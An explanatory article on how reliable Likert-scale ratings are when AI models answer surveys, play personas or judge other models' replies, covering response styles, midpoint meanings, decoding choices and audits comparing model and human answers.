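# How reliable are Likert-scale ratings of the preferences of AI models and annotators?

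## What does a Likert rating measure, and what would make it reliable?

A Likert item is a statement or question with an ordered set of labelled answers, usually five or seven. The American social psychologist Rensis Likert introduced the format in 1932 to measure attitudes. His options ran from "strongly approve" through "undecided" to "strongly disapprove"; most questionnaires today use degrees of agreement. The chosen answer is called a rating, and when the number of options is odd, the middle one is called the midpoint.

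Researchers now give Likert items to AI models. An item might read "It matters to me to finish a task once I have started it", with the options 1 (strongly disagree), 2 (disagree), 3 (neither agree nor disagree), 4 (agree) and 5 (strongly agree). A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, might answer 4. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) describes a sizeable literature that treats such answers as evidence of a model's personality, politics, appetite for risk or well-being. People and models also score the outputs of other models on numbered scales, and developers use the scores for training and evaluation. In all these cases, a 4 can come from a view about the matter or from a habit of picking 4.

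### One item, many items, and the numbers on them

Likert distinguished an item from a scale. In his sense, a scale is the sum or average of the answers to a set of items, usually eight or more, that all bear on one attitude. Each item has quirks of wording that push answers up or down, and these partly cancel when the answers are combined. In everyday usage, the row of five options for a single item is also called a "scale". Personality research on models mostly follows Likert. For example, Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a questionnaire with 300 items for five traits. An annotator who scores a chatbot's reply often gives only one number, so the effects of the question's wording can't be reduced by combining answers to different items.

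The labels on a Likert item give the order of the options but not the distances between them. "Strongly agree" is more agreement than "agree", but the labels don't specify how much more. Anyone who averages ratings assumes that the steps between options are equal. For example, if model A answers two items with 4 and 4, and model B answers them with 2 and 5, A averages 4 and B averages 3.5. But if "strongly agree" lies a long way beyond "agree", a researcher could just as fairly number the options 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8. B would then average 5, while A would still average 4.

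Statisticians have argued for decades about how much harm this assumption does. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed the articles in three psychology journals that mentioned the term "Likert". Every article that analysed ordered categories treated them as evenly spaced quantities. They showed that this practice can produce effects where none exist, hide real ones and even put two groups in the wrong order. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) agree that this is a problem and recommend regression models built for ordered categories. But Mircioiu and Atkinson (2017), in *A Comparison of Parametric and Non-Parametric Methods Applied to a Likert Scale*, ran both parametric and non-parametric analyses on European pharmacists' ratings of professional competencies. The two led to the same conclusions in almost all cases, provided there were more than 15 responses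 and the groups' answers had similar distributions.

These findings are compatible, and the condition that the distributions be similar is what matters for AI. A comparison does not meet that condition if the model gives nearly every answer on one option while the human sample's answers spread over all five.

### Whose answer is it?

*Constrained Dual Scaling for Detecting Response Styles in Categorical Data* describes survey answering as two steps, in which the respondent forms an opinion and then maps it onto the available options. Most survey researchers assume the respondent has an opinion and focus on the mapping. With AI models, it is unclear whether there is an opinion to map, and what would count as the "true" one depends on what the ratings are used for.

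An own-voice answer is one a model gives for itself, without being told to play anyone. The true answer would be whatever settled disposition the model has toward finishing tasks, but there is no outside record to check it against. The model may also have no such disposition and still produce a number, as any respondent without a view can. Survey researchers call such a number a non-attitude.

When told to answer as a 60-year-old nurse, the same model gives a persona answer. That answer is correct if it matches what such nurses would say, which a researcher can check by asking some. The model could get this right without having any preference of its own, but a strong preference could also bias the answers it gives as the nurse.

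Annotators rate qualities such as how helpful a chatbot's reply is. If the purpose is to learn an annotator's own preference, that preference is the true answer. Often, though, an AI model rates in place of people, an arrangement known as LLM-as-a-judge, and the true answer is the verdict those people would give. They may not all give the same one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, used MT-Bench, a standard collection of paired chatbot replies with several human judgments for each pair. The human judges were unanimous on 1,132 of its 1,814 comparisons, so they disagreed on more than a third.

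### How a researcher gets a number out of a model

Before a language model outputs a token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for each possible one. On a 1 to 5 item, those probabilities form a distribution over the five options. A researcher can draw a rating at random from this distribution (a sampled answer). The alternative in most text-only studies is to take the most probable number (the mode), which is what "greedy decoding" produces. A researcher can also compute the probability-weighted mean, Σ k × p(k), where p(k) is the probability of option k.

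Here is an invented distribution for the item about finishing tasks.

| Option k | Probability p(k) | k × p(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 3.70 |

The most probable rating is 3, so a researcher who takes the mode records the model as neutral. The mean is 3.7, which suggests mild agreement. A single sampled answer will be 5 in 30% of runs and 1 or 2 in 10%. Two papers could therefore report opposite findings about the same model at the same moment.

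Wang and colleagues measured how much the choice between mean and mode matters when the model is an annotator. They had four models score replies from 1 to 9 or choose between them, and checked the results against human preferences on MT-Bench and RewardBench. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the models scored replies one at a time without reasoning first, using the mean instead of the mode raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o, and from 72.2% to 79.3% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Ties explain much of this difference. The mode gave both replies the same score in 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama's, but the better reply still had the higher mean in about 70% of those ties, because the distribution contained a slight preference that the mode didn't show. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that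 scores computed from the distribution usually beat a single decoded number.

Wang and colleagues found that the distribution of ratings narrows when a model reasons before answering. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses one at a time, reasoning first reduced the average standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale normalized to run from 0 to 1. The model settles on one line of argument, after which the mean and mode of the distribution are nearly equal.

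The mean is not always the right way to read a rating. A judge's accuracy can be measured against human verdicts, but there is no such standard when a model answers for itself. When a persona stands for a whole population, the researcher also wants the spread of answers, which the mean discards. Using the mean also brings back the assumption that the steps between ratings are equal. It can be badly misleading, since a model that puts half its probability on 1 and half on 5 has a mean of 3, the same as a model that puts all its probability on 3.

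### Reliability without validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when a researcher repeats it or asks the question in an equivalent form. For people, the simplest check is to ask the same question again some weeks later. For a model, this check can reveal very little. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so an unchanged prompt produces practically the same rating every time. Repeating the question is informative only if the researcher samples the answers or changes the context around the question.

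Equivalent-form reliability is stricter. It requires differently worded items with the same meaning to get the same answer. Internal consistency applies this idea within one questionnaire, as the degree to which scores on items that target the same trait rise and fall together. It is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which compares how much respondents' total scores vary with how much they would vary if the items were unrelated. Alpha is close to 1 when respondents who score high on one item also score high on the rest, and near 0 when the items are unrelated. It needs a group of respondents who differ, so an alpha from 56 models describes how consistent the questionnaire is across that group and doesn't show that any one model answers reliably.

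Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, and a perfectly reliable measurement can have none. A respondent who answers 3 to everything will give the same answer when an item about finishing tasks is repeated or reworded. But the respondent would also answer 3 to an item about eating meat, so the rating carries no information about finishing tasks. If a second respondent always answers 2 and a third always answers 4, and agreement is scored in the same direction on every item, alpha for the three is 1, the highest possible value, even though their answers don't depend on the items' content. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested each gave a single number to all 300 items.

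### Response styles

A response style is a tendency to use a scale in a certain way regardless of what the question asks. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas review the evidence from human respondents in *Response Styles in Survey Research* and describe how each style affects the data.

- Acquiescence is agreeing with statements whatever they say; it raises averages and makes unrelated items look related.
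- Extreme responding is a preference for the ends of the scale, which widens the spread of answers and weakens correlations.
- Midpoint responding is a preference for the central option, whether out of indecision, caution or lack of interest. It pulls averages to the middle and shrinks the spread.
- Socially desirable responding is giving the answer that makes the respondent look good.

Socially desirable responding fits the definition of a response style badly, since a respondent has to understand an item's content to know which answer looks good. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* follows a framework that separates response styles, which operate regardless of content, from "response sets", and socially desirable responding belongs with the response sets. Researchers still often study it alongside response styles, as He, Bartram and colleagues did in *Response Styles and Personality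 Traits*.

Measuring a response style requires unrelated items. *Generalized tendency to make extreme trait judgements from faces* gave participants 16 statements, such as "I am a homebody" and "I eat more than I should", and counted how often each person chose 1 or 6 on a six-point scale. Nobody is likely to feel strongly about all 16, so a high count suggests a habit of choosing extreme answers. To measure social desirability, the same study used items such as "I never cover up my mistakes" and counted implausibly favorable answers.

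Response styles can create correlations between attitudes. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report a case in which health consciousness and ethnocentrism, which have no obvious link, correlated at 0.28. The correlation fell to 0.02 after the researchers controlled for response styles. Alpha is calculated from correlations between items, so response styles can inflate it in the same way. The review also cites evidence that people's response styles are stable over a year, and acquiescence over four years, so a person who gives the same answer each time may be showing a stable response style.

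### What a genuine stance has to survive

The first check on a rating's reliability is to repeat the same prompt in fresh conversations, sampling the answer each time. The second is to reword the prompt without changing its meaning. Meyer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which small changes to the prompt shifted models' answers.

Reverse-keyed items, which are worded so that agreement indicates less of the trait, do more to separate a respondent's view from a habit of agreeing. Meyer and colleagues give a pair from a neuroticism scale: "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. A worrier who answers 4 to the first should answer about 2 to the second, while a respondent who agrees with everything answers 4 to both. To score the reversed item, a researcher subtracts the rating from 6. The worrier then has scores of 4 and 4, while the respondent who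 agrees with everything has 4 and 2. Those average to 3, the midpoint of the scale, so the habit of agreeing doesn't inflate the result.

A stance should also be consistent with related stances. A model that cares about finishing tasks should give a similar rating to "I dislike leaving work half done" and disapprove of a colleague who abandons projects. Finally, a stance should predict choices. One way to test this is to give the model a long task, offer it a way out halfway through, and see whether it leaves.

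The table shows how four respondents without a genuine stance would fare.

| Test | Always answers 3 | Agrees with everything | Answers at random | Gives the answer that looks good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Rewording | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Reversal | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| Related answers | passes | fails if some are reverse-keyed | fails | usually passes |
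| Choices | fails, unless its choices split evenly | fails | fails | fails if it acts differently |

The tests also apply to the other two uses, with some changes. For an annotator, reversal means asking how unhelpful a reply is, and the choice is between two replies shown side by side. A persona that passes all five tests is consistent, but real nurses may answer differently.

The respondent in the table who always answers 3 is hard to detect. Reversing items, the best defence against yes-saying, doesn't help, because 6 minus 3 is 3. Comparing the ratings with choices might not expose the problem either, because 3 might be an accurate rating for a model that finishes half its tasks and drops the other half with no pattern.

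## What can a middle answer mean?

Survey researchers have puzzled over midpoint answers since the 1940s. A person who answers 3 to "It matters to me to finish a task once I have started it" could mean at least five things:

- Neutrality: the person has a view, and it lies halfway between agreeing and disagreeing.
- Mixed feelings: the person has strong reasons on both sides, and they roughly balance.
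- "It depends": the person finishes tasks that someone is waiting for and drops the rest.
- "I don't know": the person has no view about finishing tasks.
- Saving effort: the person leans one way but picks 3 because working out the real answer is tiring.

Scoring a 3 as more agreement than a 2 and less than a 4 makes sense when the 3 means neutrality, but not when it means "I don't know", which doesn't belong anywhere on the line from disagreement to agreement.

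There is evidence for several of these meanings. Kulas and Stachowski found in *Middle category endorsement in odd-numbered Likert response scales* that the middle option on personality items had an "it depends" connotation and that people chose it more often when the item was unclear. People also took relatively long to choose it, which is some evidence against the idea that the midpoint is mostly a shortcut. Kulas, Stachowski and Haynes found in *Middle response functioning in likert-responses to personality items* that people use the midpoint for "not applicable", even when the instructions imply that they can skip the item. Personal habit also matters. *Investigating the functioning of a middle category* found that most people who took one personality questionnaire almost never chose the middle, while a minority chose it much more often.

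The psychologist Jon Krosnick set out the effort-saving explanation in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). To answer a question well, a respondent has to recall what is relevant and combine it into a judgment. When this takes a lot of effort, some people settle for an answer that is good enough, which Krosnick calls satisficing. They may do these steps carelessly or skip them. The midpoint suits them because it looks reasonable for any question.

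### People who answer without an opinion

The classic evidence for non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, which used a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. If everyone had answered by flipping a coin, about 10 would have done so. One way to get 13 is for six people to have fixed views and the other 14 to answer at random, since about seven of the 14 would pick the same side twice by chance.

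People's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If people had instead been changing their minds gradually, the second answers should have been better predictors, because less time had passed. Converse therefore proposed a "black and white" model, in which some people have perfectly stable opinions and everyone else answers at random.

He tested the model on a question about whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. Under the model, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews must be answering at random, so the switchers' second and third answers should have a correlation of 0. The rest are a mixture of people with real opinions and people who chose the same side twice by chance, and the model predicted a correlation of 0.47 for them. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49.

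The other questions fit less well, and Converse suggested that a small third group really was changing its mind on those. He also considered whether badly written questions could explain the instability, but answers were much more stable among people who had raised the topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview, so the questions seem to have worked for people who cared about the topic.

A harder objection is that the random answerers did care, but were so evenly torn that they were equally likely to choose either side. Converse thought this was absurd for the housing question, because everyone would have to be either certain or exactly balanced. He also pointed out that making the question slightly easier or harder to agree with would distinguish the two explanations, because torn people would then favor one side, while people without an opinion would keep answering at random.

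### Asking people what their midpoint meant

Converse's respondents revealed their lack of opinion by switching sides, but people who always choose the midpoint never switch. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, asked people directly why they had chosen the midpoint.

Their data came from face-to-face interviews with 3,113 people in Britain in 2008. Each person answered one question, about the performance of the European Commission, the importance of nanotechnology to Britain, or the safety of genetically modified food. Interviewers then asked everyone who had chosen the "neither/nor" option whether they had no opinion, had an opinion "right in the middle", or meant something else. Only 16% of the midpoint answers about the Commission, 13% of those about nanotechnology and 25% of those about modified food were neutral opinions. Most of the rest came from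 people with no opinion. On the Commission question, 312 of 1,029 people (30%) chose the midpoint, but only about 5% of the 1,029 had a neutral opinion.

Sturgis and colleagues call these answers "hidden don't knows" and argue that people give them to save face. People who had no opinion but chose the midpoint reported more interest in politics or science than people who volunteered "don't know", although the difference for nanotechnology narrowly missed statistical significance. If they had chosen the midpoint to avoid effort, one would expect them to report less interest.

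The printed card of answers didn't include "don't know", so people who didn't know may have chosen the midpoint instead. The researchers checked this with a new sample of 2,084 people, half of whom got a card with a "don't know" option. On the Commission question, "don't know" answers rose by 7 percentage points, but the share choosing the midpoint stayed the same. The extra "don't know" answers came from people who would otherwise have taken a side. On modified food, the new option didn't reduce midpoint answers either.

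These percentages shouldn't be applied to surveys in general, because the researchers deliberately chose obscure topics on which many people would have no opinion. Their follow-up question also had no separate option for "it depends" or for a slight leaning, so some people with mixed feelings may have been counted as having no opinion. Still, removing the hidden don't knows changed other findings. Men and people interested in politics had appeared significantly more favourable to the Commission, but neither difference was significant afterwards, partly because the sample had become smaller.

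### What could a 3 from a language model mean?

These experiments were all on people, and some of the explanations depend on motives that a model may not have. "It depends" applies to models most easily, because a short item leaves out the circumstances, and a model may finish tasks in some circumstances and drop them in others. Neutrality and mixed feelings can also explain a model's middle answer if the model has any settled disposition on the matter. "I don't know" can explain it whether or not the model has one.

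Saving effort is a less likely explanation for a model's middle answers. A model that answers with a single number does about as much computation for a 3 as for a 5. It could still imitate people in its training text who chose the midpoint to save effort, and a model that reasons before answering could save effort by reasoning less. Embarrassment is also a doubtful motive, but training that rewards confident answers over admissions of ignorance might lead a model to choose the midpoint instead of saying it doesn't know.

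A middle answer can also have meanings specific to models. It may be a trained hedge. If a developer trains a chatbot to be even-handed about abortion, a 3 on an abortion item may reflect that training and be weak evidence of which arguments the model favours when it advises someone. A 3 may also be a substitute for refusal. A model asked in open conversation whether it enjoys its work might decline to answer or explain that it isn't sure it enjoys anything. If the prompt demands a number, 3 is the closest it can get to declining.

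A 3 can also be an average of conflicting answers. The training text includes writing by people who strongly agree and people who strongly disagree, and the model may answer with a number in between. The researcher may also get a 3 by averaging a model's answers of 1 and 5.

Which of these meanings matters depends on who is supposed to be answering. When a model answers as itself, the main worries are hedging and disguised refusal. When it plays a persona, the main worry is that it gives a group's average instead of one person's answer. For example, if half the people in a town would answer 1 and half would answer 5, a model playing a voter from that town might answer 3, which matches the average but is an answer no voter there would give. When a model judges a chatbot's reply, a 3 for helpfulness might mean that the reply is mediocre, that it is excellent apart from one serious error, or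 that the judge can't assess the subject. Human annotators' ratings can be ambiguous in the same way, and in *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some of these annotators' judgments are non-attitudes.

### Three respondents who average 3

Suppose a researcher asks three respondents ten times each, in fresh conversations, to rate the item about finishing tasks. The answers below are invented and sorted from low to high. The spread is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

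| Respondent | Ten answers | Mean | Spread | Midpoint share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always answers 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| B splits between the ends | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3 | 2 | 0% |
| C answers at random | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 3 | 1.41 | 20% |

A paper that reports only the mean would describe all three as neutral. The spread and the midpoint share show that B and C are not giving neutral answers, but they don't show whether A is neutral, hedging, declining to answer or choosing 3 out of habit.

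A longer version of the follow-up question in the British study separates these meanings: "You chose 3. Do you have a view that lies in the middle, do you have no view, does it depend on the circumstances, or would you rather not say?" Only respondents who choose the first option are claiming to be neutral.

For a model, that claim needs checking, because the same training that produced the 3 could also produce the explanation. The researcher could use Converse's idea of making the question easier or harder, and ask A to rate "I would finish a task if it needed only five more minutes" and "I would finish a task even if nobody wanted the result any more". A respondent who is neutral about the original item should usually rate the easier statement above 3 and the harder one below 3. If A chooses 3 out of habit, which reverse-keyed items would not detect, both answers will still be 3.

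The same statements help with B and C. If B is torn, the easier statement should produce more 5s and the harder one more 1s. C's average should not shift consistently, but ten answers are too few to be sure. The average of ten random answers is typically about 0.45 away from 3, so C could easily seem to agree mildly in one batch and disagree mildly in the next.

### Should the scale have a midpoint at all?

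One response to this ambiguity is to remove the midpoint so that everyone has to take a side. Early experiments randomly assigned people to answer the same question with or without a middle option. More people chose the middle when it was available. According to Sturgis and colleagues, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that removing it hardly changed the balance between the two sides, while other researchers found modest changes in no consistent direction. These experiments can't show whether a person who picks "agree" when there is no middle option has a real leaning that the middle option would have hidden, or is neutral and had to guess.

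In 2009, Neil Malhotra, Krosnick and Randall Thomas tested the case for removing the midpoint, which is that it gives people who lean one way an easy escape. They asked people at the midpoint whether they leaned toward either side, and checked whether using the answers produced better data. It didn't significantly improve validity, and grouping the leaners with people who had mildly taken a side from the start made validity worse. They concluded that people at the midpoint "belonged there". Sturgis and colleagues object that some of these people may still have chosen the midpoint instead of saying they didn't know, because the test only rules out hidden leanings.

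Researchers also disagree about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Krosnick and colleagues analysed nine experiments from three household surveys in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (2002) and found that the least educated respondents were the most likely to choose such options. The study persuaded many survey organisations to leave them out, on the grounds that they reduce the number of answers without improving the quality of the rest.

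Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, challenged that advice with a preregistered online experiment on 4,810 Americans. Everyone answered eight policy questions by choosing "support" or "oppose", and a randomly selected group could also choose "don't know". That group gave no opinion 15% of the time, and 38.5% of them chose "don't know" on the estate tax. The other group could skip any question but did so only 10 times in 19,240.

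The forced answers looked partly like guesses. People who knew little about politics split almost evenly on the estate tax when the survey had no "don't know" option. When it had one, only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax. Elkjær and Wlezien found that offering the option moved this group's opinion away from an even split on five of the eight questions, though not all of those shifts were statistically significant. Across all respondents and questions, the average shift was only 1 percentage point, which could have been chance. Forced guessing therefore seems to be a problem mainly on obscure topics and among people who know little about them.

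For surveys of people, Sturgis and colleagues recommend keeping a midpoint and asking those who choose it what they meant. Their main reservation is the extra interview time. That matters much less with a model, since a researcher can quickly ask each item with a midpoint, without one, and with the follow-up question, all in separate conversations. If a model answers 3 on a five-point scale but consistently agrees once the midpoint is removed, and also disagrees with the reversed statement, it probably leaned towards agreeing when it answered 3. If its answers without the midpoint split evenly or change with the order of the options, removing the midpoint has added guesses. Researchers face the same problem in pairwise comparisons when they decide whether to allow "equal" or "it depends" as an answer.

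## Do AI models settle on the middle, or do they take sides?

Studies have found both. Models told to answer as a described person give ratings that cluster near the middle of the scale, while models answering moral and political questions for themselves often lean consistently to one side. Much of this difference comes from what the researchers measured.

### Thirty-seven models answer as Lithuanian employees

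*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compares real employees' survey answers with those of AI models told to answer as the same people. In spring 2020, 263 employees of Lithuanian businesses rated 68 items about organisational change, engagement at work and their own performance. Most items used a 1 to 5 scale, and 17 used 1 to 7. The researchers later had 37 models fill in the whole questionnaire as each of 100 of these employees. The models saw a profile of the employee, with details such as age, education, job level and how relevant recent changes at work were to them, but not the employee's answers.

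A respondent's spread is the standard deviation of their ratings across the items. Someone who strongly agrees with some statements and strongly disagrees with others has a large spread. The average spread was 1.19 points for the employees and 0.79 for the models. The employees chose the midpoint for 21% of their answers and one of the two ends for 27%. All 37 models chose the midpoint more often and the ends less often than the employees did.

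The researchers report each model's difference from the employees. Adding those differences to the employees' own figures gives the approximate shares below.

| Respondent | Spread | Ends of the scale | Midpoint | Options in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1.19 | 27% | 21% | 52% |
| Average of 37 models | 0.79 | 5% | 38% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.03 | 12% | 27% | 61% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.88 | 13% | 26% | 61% |
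| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.72 | 2% | 32% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.66 | 0% | 48% | 52% |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.67 | 1% | 50% | 49% |

A model can avoid the ends of the scale without settling on the midpoint, and the models differ in how often they do each. GPT-5.4 mini almost never used the ends, but two thirds of its ratings were mild agreement or disagreement. Even MiniMax M3, which used the midpoint about as much as any model, took a side on half of the items. The researchers also measured how closely the ratings on each item matched the employees', where 1 is a perfect match. An artificial respondent that always answers 3, the midpoint, scored 0.40, while the lowest-scoring model scored 0.61. So the models' persona answers are too mild, but the models are far from answering 3 to everything.

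The problem seems to persist in newer models. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) repeated the test with 47 models that write out their answers, 11 of them released after the first audit. The median model scored 0.75 on the same measure, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 0.69. However, this measure captures any mismatch with people's answers, not just clustering.

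### Clustering around the expected answer

One item from the first audit, "I don't like changes", shows that the models don't always cluster at the midpoint. Of 30 employees, 8 answered 1, 13 answered 2, 8 answered 3 and one answered 4. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had each model answer the item 20 times in the role of each employee. GPT-5.4 mini gave a 2 in 552 of its 560 usable answers. Its average was 1.99, very close to the employees' 2.07, so a researcher who checked only the average would call the model accurate and miss that it gave nearly everyone the same answer.

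Gemini 3 Flash used all five options on this item, which made its ratings look more human overall than they did person by person. Its answers followed a single line of the profile, the person's rating of how relevant the changes at work were to them. For example, one of the 30 people, a 29-year-old woman, had rated the changes 9 out of 10 for relevance and disliked change more than anyone else in the group. She had answered 4 on this item, but when Gemini played her, it answered 2 nineteen times and 1 once.

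Other models behaved similarly. Across 31 models, the average correlation between a model's answer to this item and the real person's answer was 0.05, or almost no relationship. The models also exaggerated a tendency that is weak in people. Their answers had an average correlation of -0.72 with the relevance rating, compared with only -0.14 for the employees' answers.

### Can instructions or examples widen the answers?

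Several models defaulted to the middle in pilot runs, so Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė added instructions to the persona prompt that asked for "the full Likert range" and told the models not to give socially desirable answers. The figures above therefore come from models with a prompt that encouraged them to spread out their answers.

The researchers then tried two stronger interventions on six models. Explicitly telling the models to use the extremes and to answer with the natural variability of a real person raised the spread from 0.82 to 0.99, lowered midpoint use from 37% to 32% and raised use of the ends from 4% to 10%. Showing the models the complete answers of three real employees had almost no effect, with a spread of 0.81, midpoint use of 38% and use of the ends at 4%.

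Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that the gap is structural and doesn't come from the prompt. That is too strong for the first result, since the instruction closed nearly half of the gap in spread. But with the added variety, the correlations between items matched the employees' slightly less well than before, as one would expect if some of the new extreme answers were on the wrong items. The failure of the examples is better evidence for their conclusion, although three employees are a small sample to learn from.

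### What causes the clustering?

The best-tested explanation is that a model answering as a persona gives the group's average, as in the earlier example of a town split between 1 and 5. If a model reports the rounded mean, it will give the same rating every time it plays an employee with a certain profile, even if it can predict the exact distribution of answers from such employees.

The follow-up study by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė lets us test this idea because it included 14 "decision models", which return a probability for every option on the scale instead of writing an answer. When the researchers turned these probabilities into ratings by taking the rounded mean, the match with the employees' answers was between 0.59 and 0.78. When they instead drew a rating at random according to the same probabilities, the match rose to between 0.83 and 0.96. The probabilities included the less common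 answers, but rounding removed them.

Because each item's rating is drawn separately at random, a persona can strongly favor change on one item and strongly oppose it on the next. Random draws weakened the match with the employees' pattern of correlations for all 14 models, by more than half for seven of them. Other researchers have obtained more realistic distributions by letting models answer in words and converting the text into ratings.

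A statistical model with no language training also gives clustered answers. The researchers fitted a regression to the answers of the 163 employees outside their sample of 100 and used it to predict those 100 people's answers from their profiles. With rounded predictions it scored 0.64, lower than the median language model. Nobody had trained the regression to be cautious, but the profiles gave it little information. Using them improved its forecasts by only 1.0% over applying the other employees' answer frequencies to everyone. A respondent that guesses a stranger's opinion from a few facts and gives one best guess per item will produce answers in a narrow range, whether or not it has a habit of hedging.

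This explanation is less certain for models that write out their answers, because their underlying probabilities weren't tested. Two results hint that it applies to them too. First, these models gave nearly the same rating each time they played the same person. On the item about disliking change, the standard deviation over 20 attempts averaged only 0.21 points. Second, GPT-6 Luna, the one model available in both forms, scored 0.69 with written answers and 0.68 with rounded probabilities, so writing an answer narrowed the distribution about as much as rounding did. However, the researchers could not confirm that both services run the same underlying model.

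The two audits offer less evidence on other possible causes:

- **Sampling temperature.** This setting controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried six temperatures and found no clear effect on overall similarity to the employees. They didn't report midpoint use, and two of the five models ran at a fixed temperature anyway.
- **Too little reasoning.** More reasoning made three of six models more similar to the employees and three less similar. Again, the researchers didn't report midpoint use.
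- **Habits formed during the questionnaire.** A model might reduce a profile to one trait, such as "hardworking", and answer every item in that light. It might also settle on 4 for positive statements early on and keep reusing it. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė propose both as reasons why the models' answers to different scales are too alike, and either could narrow the spread too. They call them hypotheses and did not test them.
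- **Trained caution.** A hedge that a model learned for its own answers could carry over into personas. Testing this would require comparing the same model before and after that training, which neither audit did.

### How a middle answer can look like agreement

Models also sometimes tend towards the middle when they answer as themselves. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten models 47 questions about values and opinions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each, without giving them a persona. They compared each model's most common answer to each question with the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries, to see which groups the models agreed with most.

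Their agreement score for one question is 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of options. On a five-point item, identical answers score 1, answers one step apart score 0.8, and answers two steps apart score 0.6.

This score can favour some groups over others even when the model has no view. Suppose a respondent always answers 3, and two groups are each evenly split on a question. In the first group, half answer 2 and half answer 4, so everyone is one step from the midpoint and the agreement score is 0.8. In the second group, half answer 1 and half answer 5, so everyone is two steps away and the score is 0.6. Both groups average 3, and the respondent seems to agree more with the first only because its members express themselves more mildly.

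The resulting gap of 0.2 is large compared with the real differences in the study. The countries with the highest and lowest agreement, Sweden and Bulgaria, were 0.09 apart, and the largest gap between religious groups was 0.05. Wightman and colleagues therefore calculated how closely an artificial respondent that always chose the centre of the scale would agree with each social group. Its agreement differed between groups, but not in the same pattern as the models' agreement. They conclude that a tendency to give mild or extreme answers doesn't explain their main findings, although it may contribute to the results for some groups and some models.

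The main text says that Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tend to answer at the midpoint, but the appendix names Claude Opus 4.6 instead of 4.7, so it is unclear which version is meant. The appendix bases the claim about midpoint answers on a correlation: the models agreed less with people who gave more extreme answers. Midpoint answers would produce this correlation, but counting them would be stronger evidence. Also, 21 of the questions had six options and therefore no midpoint, so the closest a model could get to the middle was one of the two central options.

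The three models named had the highest overall agreement scores, between 0.70 and 0.75, while most of the others scored around 0.6. Cautious answers may have raised the three models' scores, because an answer in the middle of the scale is never more than about half the scale away from anyone's. These models may also share more of the respondents' views, and the overall score can't separate the two explanations.

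Wightman and colleagues let models refuse and did not count refusals as middle answers. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no usable answer in 21% of its attempts, compared with 1% for Mistral Large. The researchers left eight questions out of their main comparison because at least one model refused every time. One of these asked respondents to place themselves between left and right, and a cautious model might choose the middle on such a question if it had to answer.

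### Evidence that models take sides

The same European study contains evidence that models take sides. Wightman and colleagues report that when asked about gender equality and gay rights, most models either refuse to answer or support equal rights.

The *Think Again* (2025) benchmark tests models for leanings by asking for their own preferences, opinions and beliefs on 20 topics, with refusal as one of the possible answers. The models' answers showed consistent leanings.

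*Think Again* scores refusal separately from neutrality, which can greatly change the result. If a model refuses five of ten questions, answers three neutrally and takes a side on two, recording each refusal as a midpoint makes it look neutral on eight. Counting refusals separately shows that it refused half the questions and took a side on two of the five it answered. The first method hides the difference between a model with balanced opinions and one that won't discuss the subject. The Lithuanian audits couldn't make this distinction because their prompt required a number for every item.

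*Think Again* also tested whether models become more neutral when they reason before answering or reconsider an answer they have already given. Both made only a limited difference. This is evidence against the leanings being first reactions that a model would correct on reflection. It doesn't show that they are genuine stances, because a model's reasoning can also produce arguments for the answer it was already likely to give.

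*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2024) found significant moral leanings in most of the 15 models it tested. It uses dilemmas about utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. Most models favoured impartial concern for everyone's welfare and rejected harming some people to benefit others. Utilitarianism endorses that concern but sometimes allows such harm, so the models' answers didn't simply match the theory.

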